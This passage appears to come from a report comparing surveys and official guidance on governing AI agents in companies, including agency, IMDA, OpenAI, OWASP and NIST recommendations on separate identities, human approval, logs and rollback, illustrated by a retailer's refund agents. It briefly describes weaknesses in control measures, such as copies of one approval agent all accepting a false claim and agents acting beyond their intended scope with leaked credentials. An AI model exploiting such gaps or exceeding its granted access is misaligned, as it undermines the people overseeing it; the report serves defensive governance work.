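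Okta also sells identity software, but its *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) prints the survey questions. One asks whether people have "ever granted" an AI tool or agent permission to access certain things, so someone who gave access once and later withdrew it still counts as a yes. Okta found that barely half of organisations had a strategy for managing AI. A year earlier, only 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities, but that is a narrower subject, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

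Another survey, by the security company Sophos, found that 71% of organisations had suffered at least one identity-related breach in 12 months, according to 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders (Security Management, 2026). This figure covers all kinds of identity, and weak management of human identities accounted for more than 60% of root causes, so the 71% isn't an estimate of how often agents cause breaches.

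Testing whether a control reduces harm would require comparing similar companies with and without it. JumpCloud's results suggest this would be difficult. Companies in its most advanced group were almost twice as likely as those in the least advanced to have connected agents fully to their identity systems, but 35% of the advanced group also allowed high-risk actions without human review, compared with 21% of the least advanced. If separate identities halved the number of failures per agent, but companies that used them ran four times as many agents, those companies would have twice as many failures, and a simple comparison would make separate identities look harmful.

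### What the guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, six national agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint advice (CISA, 2026), *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). Later that month, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) after feedback from more than 60 companies. The table compares some recommendations from both documents with those in OpenAI's August guide.

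| Control | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | IMDA | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Split coordinating, reading and acting. Several agents approve moderate-stakes actions; a person must also approve high-stakes ones. | A person approves high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. | Require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. |
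| Separate identities | Give each agent its own keys and list it in a registry. Refuse access to unlisted agents. | Tie each identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and catalogue it centrally. | Keep agents' identities distinct from employees'. Avoid shared or long-lived credentials. |
| Rate limits | Limit resource use and interrupt long-running tasks. | Have ways to take faulty agents offline. | Enforce limits on execution and delegation. |
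| Conflict tests and rollback | Test with and without other agents present. Be able to return to known-good agent behaviour. | Test agents before release and consider whether each action is reversible. | Test combinations of tools. Define a recovery path for consequential actions. |
| Independent logs | Give agents no write access to logs. A person reviews requests to delete them. | Log all actions and make them attributable. | Record who started the task, what the agent did and what changed. |

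The three documents agree most closely on identities, and all recommend that companies keep a central list of agents. OpenAI wants the list to include each agent's owner, its business purpose, and what it can reach and do. The six agencies also recommend regularly comparing the list with the agents that are running. For the retailer, this could reveal a refund agent that someone started for a busy weekend and forgot to switch off.

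The agencies' advice on separation of duties has a weakness. They let several agents approve moderate-stakes actions together but don't recommend that those agents run on different models or check the original evidence. Three copies of the retailer's approval agent could follow this advice and still all accept "manager agreed refund" as true.

Neither the six agencies nor OpenAI distinguishes a limit for each agent from a shared budget. They also don't ask companies to overlap agents' actions in different orders and then check the shared data. The agencies' tests with other agents present might reveal a double refund, but only if the agents happened to overlap at the wrong moment.

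Their advice on rollback concerns the agent's behaviour. If the retailer replaces a faulty refund agent with last week's version, the new refunds may be correct, but the orders database still contains the old errors. The retailer needs a separate way to restore its data.

IMDA describes a conflict much like the retailer's. A support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a threshold to protect revenue.

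The six agencies also give broader advice that would rule out much of what the retailer is doing. They recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and suggest that companies first consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task. Handling payments and customers' addresses probably doesn't count as low-risk or non-sensitive. But in JumpCloud's April report, 38% of organisations in business-critical environments gave agents significantly more access than human users.

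### The OWASP list and expert agreement

On 10 December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists, released a ranked list of the top ten risks for applications that use agents. OWASP (2025) says it designed the entries in response to real incidents. For example, "Identity and Privilege Abuse" covers leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. In a summary, the security company Aikido lists isolated identities, short-lived credentials and permission checks on every action as remedies for this risk.

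More than 100 researchers, practitioners, companies and other organisations contributed to OWASP's work, according to its announcement (2025). Their input is useful evidence of what specialists worry about, but they didn't measure how much each remedy reduces harm. The six agencies, IMDA and OpenAI all refer readers to OWASP, so their agreement partly reflects shared sources.

The agencies acknowledge how little testing anyone has done, and warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agents' security. Guidance also doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it, even its author. OpenAI warned companies against shared credentials in August 2026, but its own agents had shared a credential on the package server until early July.

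### NIST's unfinished overlay for groups of agents

None of the documents in the table adapts a full catalogue of security controls to groups of agents, but NIST has proposed to do this with an overlay, which selects and adjusts controls from its existing catalogue, SP 800-53, for one kind of system. The overlay could settle, for example, whether two copies of one model count as separate parties under AC-5, the control for separation of duties.

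On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper that proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, it published an annotated outline for only one of these uses, predictive AI, and asked for comments by 13 February.

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project, originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, because an executive order required US departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". More than a year after the multi-agent overlay was proposed, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists it as a "proposed use case". The only draft there is the January outline for predictive AI, so companies have no draft of the multi-agent overlay to follow.

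### Must a person always be involved?

US officials disagreed about this at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop because people need to maintain oversight while AI pursues the goals they assign it. He was also concerned about personal and law-enforcement information leaving the agency's networks.

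Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contractor support. He would let agents do the work and report back, with restricted permissions and continuous monitoring. He considered the models too immature to be given his own permissions without strong safeguards.

The two positions may be compatible. A person who approves only the riskiest actions is arguably still in the loop, and Rojas said nothing to rule out such approvals. But the positions conflict if Phogat wants a person to approve every step. For the retailer, that would take about 333 hours of review a week, compared with 17 if staff check only large refunds and refunds to new accounts.

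IMDA agrees with Rojas about constant oversight, calling it "impractical at scale", but still wants people to approve important actions. It gives the example of Dayos, a software company that sorts requests to its IT department by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it and whether human review is realistic.

| Share of requests | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | The agent, with a reviewer checking a selection of its decisions every two weeks |
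| 30% | Repairing a failed connection | The agent diagnoses the problem, and an engineer must approve the fix |
| 10% | Changing security settings | People only |

Dayos says that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study doesn't report how many mistakes the agent made or how many of them the reviews caught, so it shows that a company can divide the work this way but not that doing so is safe.

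IMDA also warns that people tend to trust a system too much once it has performed well, and suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If the retailer's staff approve 500 large refunds in a row, each within three seconds, they probably aren't checking the evidence.
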